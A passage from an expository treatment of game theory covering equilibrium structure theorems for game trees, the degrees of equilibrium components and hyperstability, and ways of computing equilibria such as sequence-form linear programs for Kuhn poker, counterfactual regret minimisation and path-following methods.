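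As in that construction, the map changes the bonuses and keeps the rest of the payoffs. In the running example, the payoffs split up like this:

| Player and last action | Payoffs at the endings | Bonus | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, L | 7, 0 | 3.5 | 3.5, −3.5 |
| Player 1, L₁ | 10, 1 | 5.5 | 4.5, −4.5 |
| Player 1, R₁ | 2, 8 | 5 | −3, 3 |
| Player 2, l₁ | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Player 2, r₁ | 3 | 3 | 0 |
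| Player 2, l | 15, 1 | 8 | 7, −7 |
| Player 2, r | 2, 6 | 4 | −2, 2 |

For each last action, the remaining amounts add up to zero, so there is only one way to split the payoffs.

The three-ending tree shows the whole calculation. Take x = 2 and the restricted equilibrium in which B and L each have probability 0.9. Player 1's bonus for B is the average of 2 and 0, which is 1, and v(B) is 2 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 1.8. Player 1's new payoff after B and L is therefore 2 − 1 + 0.9 + 1.8 = 3.7. The same rule gives the other entries:

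| Ending | H for player 1 | H for player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1.1 | 2 |
| B, L | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| B, R | 1.7 | 0.1 |

Player 2's payoff after T stays at 2, because player 2 has no move on that path.

### Reversing the map

According to Pahl, Govindan and Wilson proved that the map is a homeomorphism by constructing an explicit inverse. One can recover the game and the strategies from H in four steps.

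1. For each last action i, average H over the endings with that last action. Since G − g averages to zero over these endings, the result is p(i) + v(i). For player 1 in the example, it is 1.1 for T and 2.7 for B. The deviations from these averages are the parts of the payoffs that the map kept, which are 1 after B and L and −1 after B and R.
2. Find the permitted strategy nearest to this vector of averages. For player 1 the vector is (1.1, 2.7), and the nearest permitted strategy plays T with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. For player 2 the vector is (1.8, 0.1), which gives L with probability 0.9 and R with probability 0.1.
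3. Subtract each strategy from its vector of averages to get v. This gives 1 for T, 1.8 for B, 0.9 for L and 0 for R.
4. Use v to recover the bonuses, and add back the parts of the payoffs found in the first step.

The second step makes every player's strategy a best reply among the permitted strategies, by the same nearest-point inequality as in the normal-form theorem. This holds for any payoffs H, so every point of the payoff space comes from a game and one of its restricted equilibria.

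The fourth step differs from the normal-form version. Let w(i) be the total probability, over all endings with last action i, that chance and the other players make the choices leading there. The bonus g(i) is part of the payoff at each of these endings, so it contributes w(i)g(i) to v(i). Write v₀(i) for the contribution of the remaining part of the payoffs. Then

g(i) = (v(i) − v₀(i)) / w(i).

For player 1's action B, the remaining part contributes 1 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.8. Playing B always leads to one of its two endings, whatever player 2 does, so w(B) is 1 and the bonus is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. For player 2's action L, the remaining part is zero and w(L) is 0.9, the probability that player 1 plays B. The bonus is 0.9/0.9 = 1, which is player 2's original payoff after B and L.

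The second step finds each player's strategy from that player's own vector, so all the strategies are known before the division. The calculation is therefore not circular, even though w depends on the strategies.

### Where the proof needs positive probabilities

Every path must have positive probability because the proof divides by w(i). In a table, adding a bonus of 1 to a pure strategy raises its expected payoff by 1, whatever the other players do, but in a tree the same bonus raises v(i) by only w(i).

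Suppose player 1 in the running example opens by playing L with probability 0.4 and R with probability 0.6. Player 2's bonuses for l₁ and r₁ are then multiplied by 0.4, and those for l and r by 0.6. Player 1's bonuses always count in full, because player 2 gets exactly one move and cannot prevent player 1 from completing any sequence.

Chance can also reduce the weight. In Kuhn poker, "check" with the king is player 1's last action only if player 2 checks too. Player 1 receives the king in a third of deals, so the weight of this bonus is one third of the probability that player 2 checks in reply, and it is zero if player 2 always bets after a check.

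When the weight is zero, the bonus has no effect on v, so one cannot recover it from H. For example, without the restriction, the three-ending tree at x = 2 has an equilibrium in which player 1 plays T and player 2 plans R. Player 2's value of H is 0 after B and L and 1 after B and R, and both values depend only on the probabilities of L and R. If player 2's payoff after B and L rises from 1 to 5, the same strategies are still an equilibrium and H does not change. Two different games therefore have the same image, so the map has no inverse.

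Weakening the restriction further does not avoid the problem. The inverse is continuous for every fixed restriction, but it can become arbitrarily sensitive as the permitted strategies approach the full set. For example, if player 1 plays B with probability 0.001, recovering player 2's bonuses multiplies any change in v by 1,000.

This also changes the argument for the theorem's second part. In the normal-form case, the map from the payoff space to itself can move a point only a bounded distance if we hold the fixed part of the payoffs constant. Here the division can move points much further, even if we hold everything except the bonuses constant. But for a fixed restriction, every weight lies between some positive minimum and 1. The numerator in the formula for g(i) differs from p(i) + v(i) by a bounded amount, so if p(i) + v(i) is very large in absolute value, g(i) is also large and has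 the same sign, and so is any weighted average of g(i) and p(i) + v(i). The solutions for a given game therefore stay in a bounded region as we deform the map into the identity, and their signs sum to +1.

A tree with generic payoffs therefore has an odd number of restricted equilibria. At x = 2, the only restricted equilibrium has degree +1. Near the corresponding point, small changes in the averages don't change either player's nearest permitted strategy. The map therefore shifts the bonuses and stretches them by positive factors, which preserves orientation.

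As the restriction weakens, any limit of restricted equilibria is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, but some Nash equilibria are not such limits. At x = 2, no restricted equilibrium comes close to T, which is consistent with the degree of 0 listed in the table for the equilibria with that outcome. Pahl proves in general that if the permitted strategies are close enough to the full set, the degrees of the restricted equilibria near an equilibrium component sum to the component's degree in the normal form.

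### Without the restriction

For ordinary equilibrium outcomes, where some paths may have probability zero, *Structure theorems for game trees* gives a weaker description. The graph over the payoffs at the endings is the closure of a union of finitely many pieces, which means it contains the pieces and the points they approach. Each piece is diffeomorphic to a path-connected open subset of the payoff space, meaning that a smooth one-to-one map with a smooth inverse takes one onto the other.

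The three-ending tree has seven such pieces, one for each set of endings that can have positive probability. Let t be player 1's payoff after T, l the payoff after B and L, and r the payoff after B and R. Let m be the average of l and r, weighted by player 2's probabilities of playing L and R.

| Endings with positive probability | Player 1's payoffs | Player 2's preference after B |
|---|---|---|
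| T | l < t or r < t | Any |
| B, L | l > t | L |
| B, R | r > t | R |
| T and B, L | l = t | L |
| T and B, R | r = t | R |
| B, L and B, R | m > t | Indifferent |
| All three | m = t | Indifferent |

The top three pieces each lie above an open set of games, with one outcome per game. The other four exist only where two payoffs are exactly equal, which removes a dimension, but in each of them the probabilities of the endings can vary, which restores it. For example, if l = t and player 2 prefers L, the payoffs have five free dimensions and the probability of B is the sixth. These four pieces correspond to the vertical part of the bent line.

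The graph has finitely many smooth pieces because polynomial equations and inequalities describe the equilibria of a finite game, and any set described this way breaks up into finitely many such pieces. The theorem also shows that the pieces with the same dimension as the payoff space, together with their limits, make up the whole graph. No part of the graph extends into a higher dimension, as the line segments of strategies behind T do, and any part of lower dimension lies within the limits of these pieces.

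The main information lost, compared with the theorem for restricted strategies, is how the pieces join. When r is below t and player 2 prefers L, the T piece continues straight across l = t, and the mixtures of T with B and L branch off from it. When r is above t, the T piece ends where those mixtures begin. The description by pieces allows both arrangements, so it gives no signed count that stays constant from game to game and does not imply that the number of outcomes is generically odd.

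It also makes equilibria harder to trace as payoffs change. Someone who starts at T with x = 0 and raises x reaches the junction at x = 1, where one branch stays at T, the other leads through mixtures to B and L, and the graph doesn't determine which to follow. If each action must have a probability of at least 0.1, the path through the same games has no junction. The algorithm that Govindan and Wilson based on their theorem restricts strategies in this way.

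## Which equilibria survive small changes in the payoffs?

The payoffs in a model are usually estimates, so an equilibrium that exists only for those exact values is a poor prediction. In a game tree, the question has to be about sets of equilibria, because most equilibria are not isolated. If a player changes their plan for a node that play never reaches, and the change gives nobody a reason to deviate, the new plans are also an equilibrium with the same outcome.

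In the running example, the equilibria in which player 1 opens with L and player 2 answers with l₁ differ only in the players' plans after R. They form an equilibrium component, a maximal connected set of Nash equilibria. Every finite game has finitely many components. For almost all payoffs at the endings of a tree, all equilibria in a component have the same outcome (Kreps and Wilson, cited in Demichelis, Ritzberger and Swinkels, *The Simple Geometry of Perfect Information Games*, 2002). If a component survives small changes in the payoffs, so does its outcome, at least approximately.

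### The degree of a component

An isolated equilibrium of a generic game has degree +1 or −1. To define the degree of a component, we surround it with a small neighbourhood with no other equilibria inside it or on its edge. We then change the payoffs in the table slightly to make the game generic, and add up the degrees of the equilibria in the neighbourhood. Pahl explains that this sum is the same for every generic game close enough to the original.

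The sum is constant for the same reason that the signs of all equilibria sum to +1, as long as no equilibrium crosses the edge of the neighbourhood. Small enough changes cannot cause a crossing, because if arbitrarily small changes could put an equilibrium on the edge, the original game would have one there too, and it has none.

A component with a non-zero degree must therefore survive, because the sum would be zero if a nearby generic game had no equilibrium in the neighbourhood. A nearby non-generic game is a limit of generic ones, and the limit of their equilibria is an equilibrium of that game. Since the degrees of all components sum to +1, every game has at least one component that survives.

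A degree of zero settles less. The nearby equilibria may all disappear, or they may always remain in groups that cancel.

### From the table to the tree

This definition lets every payoff in the table vary. In the running example, the full table has 32 payoffs. Merging player 1's duplicate strategies reduces this to 24, using enabling strategies reduces it to 18, and the tree has 12. With fewer payoffs to vary, a component has fewer ways to disappear, so its degree might seem to depend on how the game is described.

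Pahl proves that removing redundant strategies, including those equivalent to mixtures of others, never changes the degree. The proof uses the index, which is defined by maps whose fixed points are the equilibria. Going from the larger strategy set to the smaller one, applying such a map there, and returning gives a map on the larger set. Its fixed points correspond to those of the map on the smaller set and have the same index. The 32, 24 and 18 payoffs therefore all give the same degrees.

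The last step, from 18 payoffs to 12, is harder. Govindan and Wilson's theorem assigns degrees only to restricted equilibria, not to the equilibria of the original game, and Pahl calls the resulting theory "inherently incomplete". The degrees near a component always sum to an integer, but that integer could in principle keep changing as the restriction weakens.

Pahl shows that the sum converges to the component's normal-form degree, so the limit does not depend on how one restricts the strategies. One can therefore find the degree without writing out the normal-form table.

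For the running example, suppose every action must have probability at least 0.01. Player 1 then sometimes opens with L, so player 2 answers L with l₁ as often as permitted, and L is worth 6.93 to player 1. There are exactly three restricted equilibria, each close to a different component:

| Outcome of the component | Plans for unreached moves | Nearby restricted equilibrium | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
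| R, l, L₁ | Any answer to L | Each player uses these moves as often as permitted | +1 |
| R, r, R₁ | Any answer to L | Each player uses these moves as often as permitted | +1 |
| R, then both players mix | l₁ with probability at most 26/35 | None | 0 |
| L, l₁ | l with probability from 1/6 to 2/3 | L as often as permitted, L₁ with probability 5/18, l with probability 7/15 | −1 |

The first two restricted equilibria are strict, so they have degree +1. The last must have degree −1 because the total is +1.

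The component with degree 0 contains the equilibrium from the first section in which player 2 threatens to answer L with r₁. This equilibrium survives every small change in the tree's 12 payoffs, because player 2 never carries out the threat. But some small changes in the table eliminate it. If player 2 gets a small reward for planning l₁ even when player 1 opens with R, then l₁ is always better than r₁, and player 1 prefers L to the payoff of 5.2 from the mixed outcome.

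The tree also makes the determinants smaller. In Pahl's tree-based formula the matrix has one row for each of the players' last actions, while in the normal form it has one for each pure strategy:

| Game | Rows using last actions | Rows using pure strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 7 | 8 |
| Kuhn poker | 24 | 128 |
| Von Stengel's tree with 20 opening moves | 60 | 1,048,596 |

This saving applies to each equilibrium whose sign we need. We still have to find all the restricted equilibria near the component, or show that there are none.

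### Beer and quiche

Cho and Kreps's beer–quiche game (1987) is a standard test of theories about which equilibria are reasonable. A sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and knows which. The sender orders beer or quiche for breakfast. A receiver sees the order but not the sender's type, and decides whether to fight. The strong type prefers beer and the weak type prefers quiche. Getting the preferred breakfast is worth 1 to the sender and avoiding a fight is worth 2. The receiver gets 1 for fighting a weak sender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The sender's payoff comes first:

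| Type and order | No fight | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, beer | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Strong, quiche | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Weak, beer | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Weak, quiche | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has two equilibrium components. In one, both types order beer and the receiver does not fight, but would fight with probability at least 1/2 after quiche. The weak type gets 2 and cannot gain by switching to quiche. In the other, both types order quiche and the receiver does not fight, but would fight with probability at least 1/2 after beer. The strong type gets 2 and cannot gain by switching to beer.

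To find the degree of the quiche component, Pahl gives every action a small minimum probability, say 0.01. Near this component, the weak type strictly prefers quiche because it earns almost 3 from quiche and at most 2 from beer. It therefore orders beer only 1% of the time, while the strong type orders beer at least 1% of the time. After seeing beer, the receiver believes the sender is weak with probability at most 0.1, and so fights as rarely as permitted. But in every equilibrium in the component, the receiver fights at least half the time after beer. The restricted game therefore has no equilibrium near the component, and the same argument applies to any smaller minimum. The quiche component has degree 0, so the beer component has degree +1.

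We can check the beer component directly. With a minimum probability of 0.01, the only restricted equilibrium has the strong type ordering quiche 1% of the time and the weak type 9% of the time. After quiche, the receiver thinks both types are equally likely and fights with probability 0.51, which makes the weak type indifferent between beer and quiche.

The quiche component also has degree 0 under other restrictions, but sometimes for a different reason. Suppose the weak type must order beer at least 1.8% of the time and the strong type at least 0.1%, with very small minimums for the receiver. In one restricted equilibrium near the component, the strong type orders beer as rarely as permitted. A beer drinker is then twice as likely to be weak as strong, so the receiver fights. In another, the strong type orders beer 0.2% of the time, which makes the receiver indifferent, and the receiver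 fights beer drinkers just over half the time, which makes the strong type indifferent. These two equilibria have degrees +1 and −1, which sum to 0. An outcome whose component has degree 0 can therefore survive some patterns of mistakes.

Small changes in the payoffs at the eight endings do not eliminate the quiche outcome either. Both types order quiche, so the receiver never has to respond to beer, and the threat to fight for certain after beer deters the strong type by a wide margin. As in the running example, eliminating the outcome requires a change that cannot be made through the payoffs in this tree, such as a small reward to the receiver for planning not to fight after beer, given even when both types order quiche.

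### Games in which players see every move

In games with perfect information, every information set contains a single node. Demichelis and colleagues show that, for generic payoffs in these games, one component has degree +1 and all the others have degree 0. The component with degree +1 contains the backward-induction equilibrium, which one finds by choosing the best action at the last decision nodes and then working back to the root.

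Earlier results show that any component with a non-zero degree contains a set of equilibria that is stable in Mertens' sense, and that every such set contains an equilibrium whose outcome is subgame perfect. A generic game with perfect information has only one subgame perfect equilibrium, so only one component can have a non-zero degree. The degrees of all components sum to +1, so that component has degree +1.

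The components also have simple shapes. With two players, each is convex, so mixing the plans of two equilibria in the same component gives another equilibrium in it. With three players this can fail. In an example from Demichelis and colleagues, player 1 can stop the game, with payoffs (5, 0, 0), or pass the move to player 2. Player 2 can stop, with payoffs (0, 3, 3), or pass to player 3, who chooses between (9, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1). If player 2 stops with probability a and player 3 chooses (9, 1, 2) with probability c, passing is worth

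(1 − a)(1 + 8c)

to player 1. Stopping is optimal if this is at most 5. It is exactly 5 when a = 0 and c = 1/2, and again when a = 4/9 and c = 1. Halfway between these points, where a = 2/9 and c = 3/4, passing is worth about 5.4, so player 1 would no longer stop.

Every component of a generic game with perfect information is nevertheless contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point without leaving itself. Moving all plans towards the subgame perfect equilibrium does not always achieve this, because the plans can stop being an equilibrium along the way. In the example, if player 2 is passing and player 3 switches to the better choice, (9, 1, 2), player 1 will want to pass too. Demichelis and colleagues instead work back from the end of the tree. At each unreached node, they move the plan towards the action that is worst for the player who would have to leave the path of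 play to head towards that node. This makes deviating less attractive, so the plans remain an equilibrium at every step.

For exceptional payoffs, the Nash equilibria can form a loop that cannot shrink to a point, but the subgame perfect equilibria always form a contractible set. The graph of subgame perfect equilibria over the payoffs at the endings is homeomorphic to the space of payoffs, with no restriction on strategies. In Govindan and Wilson's three-ending tree, subgame perfection removes the extra branch because that branch depends on player 2's empty threat. This version of the structure theorem does not cover trees with hidden moves.

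### Robustness in every equivalent game

In 1997 Govindan and Wilson conjectured that a component has non-zero degree exactly when it survives all small changes in its own payoff table. Hauk and Hurkens gave a counterexample in 2002. They proposed instead that non-zero degree is equivalent to hyperstability, a condition from Kohlberg and Mertens. A component is hyperstable if it survives small payoff changes in every equivalent game, including games that add strategies equivalent to mixtures of existing ones.

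In every finite game, a component with non-zero degree is hyperstable, because adding redundant strategies doesn't change the degree. In *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, Pahl and Pimienta (2025) prove the converse for two-player trees with perfect recall and generic payoffs. If a component of such a tree has degree 0, there is an equivalent game in which arbitrarily small payoff changes eliminate it.

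They illustrate the construction with an entry game. Player 1 can stay out, which gives both players 2, or enter a game in which the players choose simultaneously:

| | ℓ | r |
|---|---|---|
| L | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| R | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Player 1 entering and playing L while player 2 plays ℓ is a strict equilibrium, with degree +1. In the only other component, player 1 stays out because player 2 plans r with probability at least 1/3. The degrees of all components sum to +1, so this component has degree 0.

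To eliminate this second component, Pahl and Pimienta add a chance move. With a small probability ε, player 1 must play a modified game in which player 1's payoff from L against r is 2 instead of 0. Player 1 knows when this happens, but player 2 cannot tell it from ordinary entry. In the modified game, L is better than R for player 1 whatever player 2 does. If player 1 otherwise stays out, player 2 moves only in the modified game, expects L, and chooses ℓ. But then player 1 prefers to enter. The new game is equivalent to the original when ε is zero, and its payoff table differs only slightly when ε is small.

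This construction partly answers the complaint that the table permits meaningless payoff changes, such as rewards for unused plans. A small chance of being forced into a rarely played part of the game can have the same effect. Someone certain that the original tree lists every possibility can still reject the test, because the outcome in which player 1 stays out survives all small changes to that tree's own payoffs.

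The proof also gives a practical way to find the degree of a component. For each player who can visibly depart from the equilibrium path, Pahl and Pimienta define an excluded game, which contains that player's deviations and the opponent's responses to them. They then add up the degrees of the excluded game's equilibria that give the deviating player a payoff no higher than the original outcome does. The component's degree is the product of these sums and the degree of the play on the path.

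For the quiche outcome, the sender's excluded game is as follows. The two letters give the orders of the strong and weak types, and the columns give the receiver's response to beer:

| | No fight | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| BQ | 3, 0.9 | 1.2, 0 |
| QB | 2, 0.9 | 1.8, 1 |
| BB | 2.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 |

Its equilibria give the sender payoffs of 3, 1.8 and 1.875. The first two are strict and each have degree +1, and the third is mixed and has degree −1. On the equilibrium path, the sender's expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1. Only the last two equilibria give the sender 2.1 or less, and their degrees sum to 0, so one factor in the product is 0, which agrees with Pahl's calculation.

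The method also works for repeated games. Pahl and Pimienta consider two rounds of a coordination game with payoffs (4, 1) if the players choose T and L, (1, 4) if they choose B and R, and zero otherwise. Playing T and L twice gives player 2 a total of only 2. Player 2 could give up the first-round payoff to try for 4 in the second round, and whether this deviation is profitable depends on how the players would coordinate after it. The second-round equilibria that deter it have degrees +1 and −1, and the component's degree is 0. If the players instead alternate between the two pure equilibria, each gets a total of 5. A player who deviates in the first round can get at most 4 in the second, so every second-round equilibrium deters the deviation, and the component has degree +1.

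The equivalence between non-zero degree and hyperstability remains a conjecture for games with three or more players. The two-player proof uses the fact that an outcome has non-zero degree if it is the only outcome of its component and gives every ending positive probability. This can fail with three players, as in the example by Solan and Solan. The theorem also does not cover two-player games with exceptional payoffs.

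Govindan and Wilson proved in 2005 that, in any finite game, a component of equilibria has a non-zero degree exactly when it is uniformly hyperstable, which means that a single bound on the payoff changes works for all equivalent games. Ordinary hyperstability lets the bound depend on the equivalent game.

### Robustness and rational play

A signed count of equilibria is not based on a theory of how people reason, and Pahl and Pimienta acknowledge that a purely topological test might select equilibria with undesirable properties. They offer their theorem as a reply. In the games it covers, a component of equilibria has non-zero degree if and only if it is robust to payoff changes and unaffected by redundant strategies, and one can defend both requirements without topology. Every hyperstable component also contains a sequential equilibrium, in which every player's plan is optimal at every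 information set given suitable beliefs. In generic signalling games such as beer–quiche, hyperstable outcomes pass the standard tests of what a receiver may reasonably infer from an unexpected message.

These replies make a convincing case against outcomes with degree 0, but they don't show that players will reach an outcome with a non-zero degree. Govindan and colleagues report that equilibria with degree −1 are unstable under any reasonable process of learning or adjustment. Some equilibria with degree +1 are unstable too. Hofbauer observed that this is true of the equilibrium of the three-option matching game in which both players mix all their options. If both players shift slightly towards the same option, their payoffs rise, so they have a reason to shift further.

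Demichelis and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that a component can be stable under a broad class of evolutionary processes only if its degree equals its Euler characteristic. The Euler characteristic depends on the component's shape and is 1 for any contractible set. In the running example, the component in which player 1 opens with L survives every small change in the payoffs, but it is contractible and has degree −1, so it cannot be stable under these processes.

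In generic games with perfect information, only the backward-induction component meets the condition. If evolution settles on any component, it must be that one, which gives backward induction some support that does not assume rational players. But meeting the condition does not guarantee stability. Demichelis and colleagues point to a game by Cressman and Schlag in which the backward-induction component is unstable under the replicator dynamics, a standard model in which strategies that earn more than average become more common.

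## How are equilibria computed from the compact forms?

By Kuhn's theorem, a player with perfect recall can replace a mixed strategy with a realization plan, and the sequence form describes all realization plans with a short list of linear constraints. An equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game can then be found by solving a linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints. Other two-player games lead to a slightly harder kind of linear problem. With three or more players, the equilibrium conditions are not linear, and one family of methods follows a path whose existence depends on the structure theorems.

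### Zero-sum games as a linear program

In a zero-sum game, player 1 wants the realization plan x with the highest guaranteed payoff, while player 2 chooses a plan y to minimize player 1's payoff. This problem isn't yet a linear program, because the payoff contains products of entries of x and entries of y.

To remove y, hold x fixed for a moment. For each of player 2's sequences τ, let c(τ) be the sum, over the endings where player 2's sequence is τ, of player 1's payoff times the probability that chance and player 1 make their choices on the path there. Player 2's problem is then to minimise the sum of c(τ)y(τ) subject to the sequence-form constraints. Every linear program has a dual, which has one unknown for each constraint of the original and the same optimal value. Here the dual has an unknown v(I) for each of player 2's information sets and one more, v₀, for the empty sequence. It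 maximises v₀ subject to

v₀ ≤ c(∅) + the sum of v(I) over player 2's first information sets,

v(I) ≤ c(τ) + the sum of v(I′) over player 2's next information sets after τ.

The second condition applies to every information set I and every sequence τ that ends with an action at I. At the optimum, v(I) is the lowest payoff player 2 can hold player 1 to from I onwards, weighted by the probability that chance and player 1 play towards I.

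Player 2's plan no longer appears, and each c(τ) is linear in x. We can therefore let x vary again and solve a linear program that maximises v₀ over x and v together. The dual of this program gives player 2's optimal plan.

The program has one unknown for each of player 1's sequences and one for each of player 2's information sets, plus v₀. In von Stengel's tree with 20 opening moves, that makes 43 unknowns, while the linear program for the full table has more than a million. Linear programs take polynomial time to solve, so solving a two-player zero-sum tree with perfect recall takes time polynomial in its size.

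### Solving Kuhn poker

In Kuhn poker, each player puts 1 into the pot and receives a jack, queen or king. A bet or a call adds 1, and the higher card wins if nobody folds. The linear program has 20 unknowns. It has 7 equations for player 1's plan and 13 inequalities for player 2's sequences.

One optimal plan for player 1 is never to bet. If player 2 bets, player 1 folds a jack, calls with a queen one time in three, and always calls with a king. After player 1's check, player 2's options contribute the following amounts to player 1's expected payoff:

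| Player 2's card | Player 2 checks | Player 2 bets | v(I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Queen | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| King | −1/3 | −7/18 | −7/18 |

With a jack, for example, player 2 faces a queen or a king with probability 1/6 each. Checking loses 1 to either card, which contributes 2/6 to v₀. Bluffing breaks even against a queen, because player 1 calls a third of the time and wins 2, and otherwise folds and loses 1. Bluffing loses 2 against a king, which again contributes 2/6. Player 1 never bets, so the other three information sets contribute nothing. The sum is v₀ = 1/3 + 0 − 7/18 = −1/18, so player 1 can guarantee this value.

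Player 1 cannot do better, because player 2 has a plan that holds player 1 to the same amount. After a check, player 2 always bets a king, bets a jack one time in three, and checks a queen. After a bet, player 2 always calls with a king, calls with a queen one time in three, and folds a jack. Player 1's best replies then contribute −1/3 with a jack, −1/9 with a queen and 7/18 with a king, which again add up to −1/18, so player 1 loses an average of 1/18 per hand by moving first.

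Player 1 has other optimal plans. For any α from 0 to 1/3, player 1 can bluff with a jack with probability α, bet a king with probability 3α, and call with a queen with probability α + 1/3. Player 2 cannot exploit the bluffs, because player 2 is indifferent between calling and folding when holding a queen and facing a bet.

### One learner at each information set

A general-purpose linear-program solver may need too much time and memory for very large trees. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) instead improves the strategies over many rounds of simulated play. Carminati and colleagues describe it as a learning method with a separate learner at each decision point. A player's regret is how much more the best fixed strategy would have earned than the player did, against the same opponent strategies. If both players' average regret per round goes to zero in a zero-sum game, their average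 plans approach an equilibrium.

In the running example, player 1 can improve plans such as LR₁ against l₁l only by changing both moves, so separate learners might seem certain to get stuck there.

CFR avoids the trap because its scores for actions at an information set don't depend on the player's own probability of getting there. It scores each action by its counterfactual value, which is the payoff from choosing the action there and then following the current strategy, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent play towards that information set. L₁ therefore scores 10 and R₁ scores 2, even though player 1 never reaches the choice between them. The learner there moves to L₁, which raises the score of R at the root from 2 to 10, and the learner at the root then moves to R.

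The local scores add up exactly to the payoff differences that matter. If a player with perfect recall switches from the current strategy to a plan x, the gain is

the sum, over the player's information sets I, of x(σ) × the local gain at I,

where σ is the sequence leading to I. The local gain compares x's choice at I with the current one, leaving later moves as they are. To prove this, write each action's value as the payoffs at endings where it is the player's last action plus the values of the information sets that follow. In the sum, the value of each later information set appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. In the example, switching from LR₁ to RL₁ has a local gain of 2 − 7 = −5 at the root and 10 − 2 = 8 at the later information set. The total is 3, which is the difference between 10 and 7.

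Summing this equation over all rounds shows that a player's total regret is at most the sum of the positive local regrets, since x(σ) is between 0 and 1. Keeping every local regret small therefore keeps the total regret small. The formula requires a single number x(σ) for each information set, which perfect recall guarantees.

The usual local learner is regret matching, which chooses each action with probability proportional to its accumulated positive regret. With n actions whose values differ by at most D, the local regret after T rounds is at most D√(nT). The average regret is therefore at most D√(n/T), so making this bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. In Kuhn poker, where D is at most 4/3, the bound guarantees that the two players' average regrets sum to less than 0.01 after about five million rounds. Convergence is usually much faster in practice.

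The averages must be averages of realization plans, because averaging the local probabilities can produce a strategy with a different payoff, as in the running example above. The convergence guarantee also requires a two-player zero-sum game. In other games, all players can have low regret without their average plans being close to a Nash equilibrium.

Each round of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) takes time proportional to the size of the strategy description. Carminati and colleagues report that newer variants are significantly faster, and that other techniques build on CFR, for example by solving a simplified game first and then refining parts of it during play. They list notable results on large games in poker, Stratego and Diplomacy.

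### Two players with general payoffs

When the payoffs don't sum to zero, player 2 no longer tries to minimise player 1's payoff, so one linear program cannot describe both players. But each player's best-reply problem is still linear when the other's plan is fixed. We can write down the constraints of both problems and their duals and require that each player use only optimal sequences.

The shortfall of a player's sequence is how much worse the sequence is than the best choice at its last information set. The sequence's probability and shortfall must both be nonnegative, and at least one must be zero. A system of linear constraints with such either-or conditions is called a linear complementarity problem. The one here is about as large as the zero-sum program.

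Robert Wilson's *Computing Equilibria of Two-Person Games from the Extensive Form* (1972) presents a method that keeps the normal form but generates pure strategies from the tree only as needed. According to Hou, Cao and Dang's *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2026), Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel applied Carlton Lemke's 1965 algorithm to the sequence form in 1996, and Koller and Pfeffer demonstrated the method's efficiency in practice in 1997.

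Lemke's algorithm adds an artificial variable, z, that makes the problem easy at first. In the version by von Stengel and colleagues, each player starts with an arbitrary plan and must give it weight z. The remaining weight, 1 − z, goes to sequences that are best replies to the opponent's current mixture. The players use only their starting plans at z = 1 and are in equilibrium at z = 0.

Between these points, the solutions form a path of straight segments. A segment ends when some sequence's probability or shortfall reaches zero, and the other of the two may then rise. Except in degenerate cases, this rule leaves exactly one way to continue. Sometimes z has to increase for a while before it can fall to zero.

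In the running example, suppose both players start by giving every move equal probability. RL₁ then gives player 1 an expected payoff of 5.5, compared with 5 from RR₁ and 3.5 from L, and player 2's best replies are l₁ and l. These choices stay optimal as z falls, so the path runs straight to the equilibrium with payoffs 10 and 15. If player 1 instead starts by following R with R₁ with probability 0.9, and player 2 starts by answering R with r with probability 0.9, the path leads to the equilibrium with payoffs 8 and 6.

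Von Stengel and colleagues show that if the starting plans give every strategy positive probability, the computed equilibrium is normal-form perfect, meaning it is a limit of equilibria in which players sometimes make mistakes. However, Lemke's method may need exponentially many steps.

### Following the equilibrium graph

The structure theorems support a method that also works with three or more players. We give each player a fixed bonus for some of their strategies, large enough to make the equilibrium obvious. We then shrink the bonuses and track how the equilibrium changes.

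The battle of the sexes shows how this works. Add a bonus k to both of player 1's payoffs in row t. When k is large, player 1 plays t and player 2 answers with l. The path then runs as follows:

| Bonus k | Player 1 | Player 2 | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to −3 | t | l | 1 |
| Stays at −3 | Probability of t falls from 1 to 0.6 | l | 0 |
| Rises from −3 to 2 | Probability of t stays at 0.6 | Probability of l falls from 1 to 0 | −6.25 |
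| Stays at 2 | Probability of t falls from 0.6 to 0 | r | 0 |
| Falls from 2 without limit | b | r | 1 |

The path passes through k = 0 three times, first at (t, l), then at the mixed equilibrium, and finally at (b, r). One run therefore finds all three equilibria of the original game.

The last column is the determinant that gave the degrees of these equilibria in the structure theorem. Its sign shows whether the bonus is falling or rising, so an equilibrium has degree +1 if the path reaches it while the bonus is falling and −1 if the bonus is rising. In a generic game, a run that stops at the first equilibrium always returns one with degree +1.

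The path cannot branch in generic cases because of the coordinates that the theorem provides. As the bonus varies, the game moves along a straight line in the payoff space. The theorem's map f sends each point of that space to a game, and the points that f sends to the line correspond to the equilibria along it. If the payoff space has m dimensions, finding these points means solving m equations in m + 1 unknowns, which are the point's m coordinates and the size of the bonus. For almost every choice of bonuses, the equations leave only one direction in which the solution can move without reversing, and a fork would require more than one.

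The path cannot stop or escape to infinity at a finite bonus either, because the solutions stay bounded as long as the bonus does. Only one equilibrium exists when the bonus is very large, so the path cannot return there and must continue until the bonus is very negative. The bonus therefore crosses zero an odd number of times along the path.

In 2003 Govindan and Wilson based their "global Newton method" for normal-form games on this argument. Like Newton's method, it finds the direction of each step from the derivative matrix, but it uses the determinant to let the path turn around where the matrix has no inverse. The path consists of straight segments with two players and curved segments with more. Blum, Shelton and Koller explain in *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011, first appeared in 2006) that the steps match those of the Lemke–Howson algorithm if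 only one strategy in a two-player game receives a bonus.

### The same method on trees

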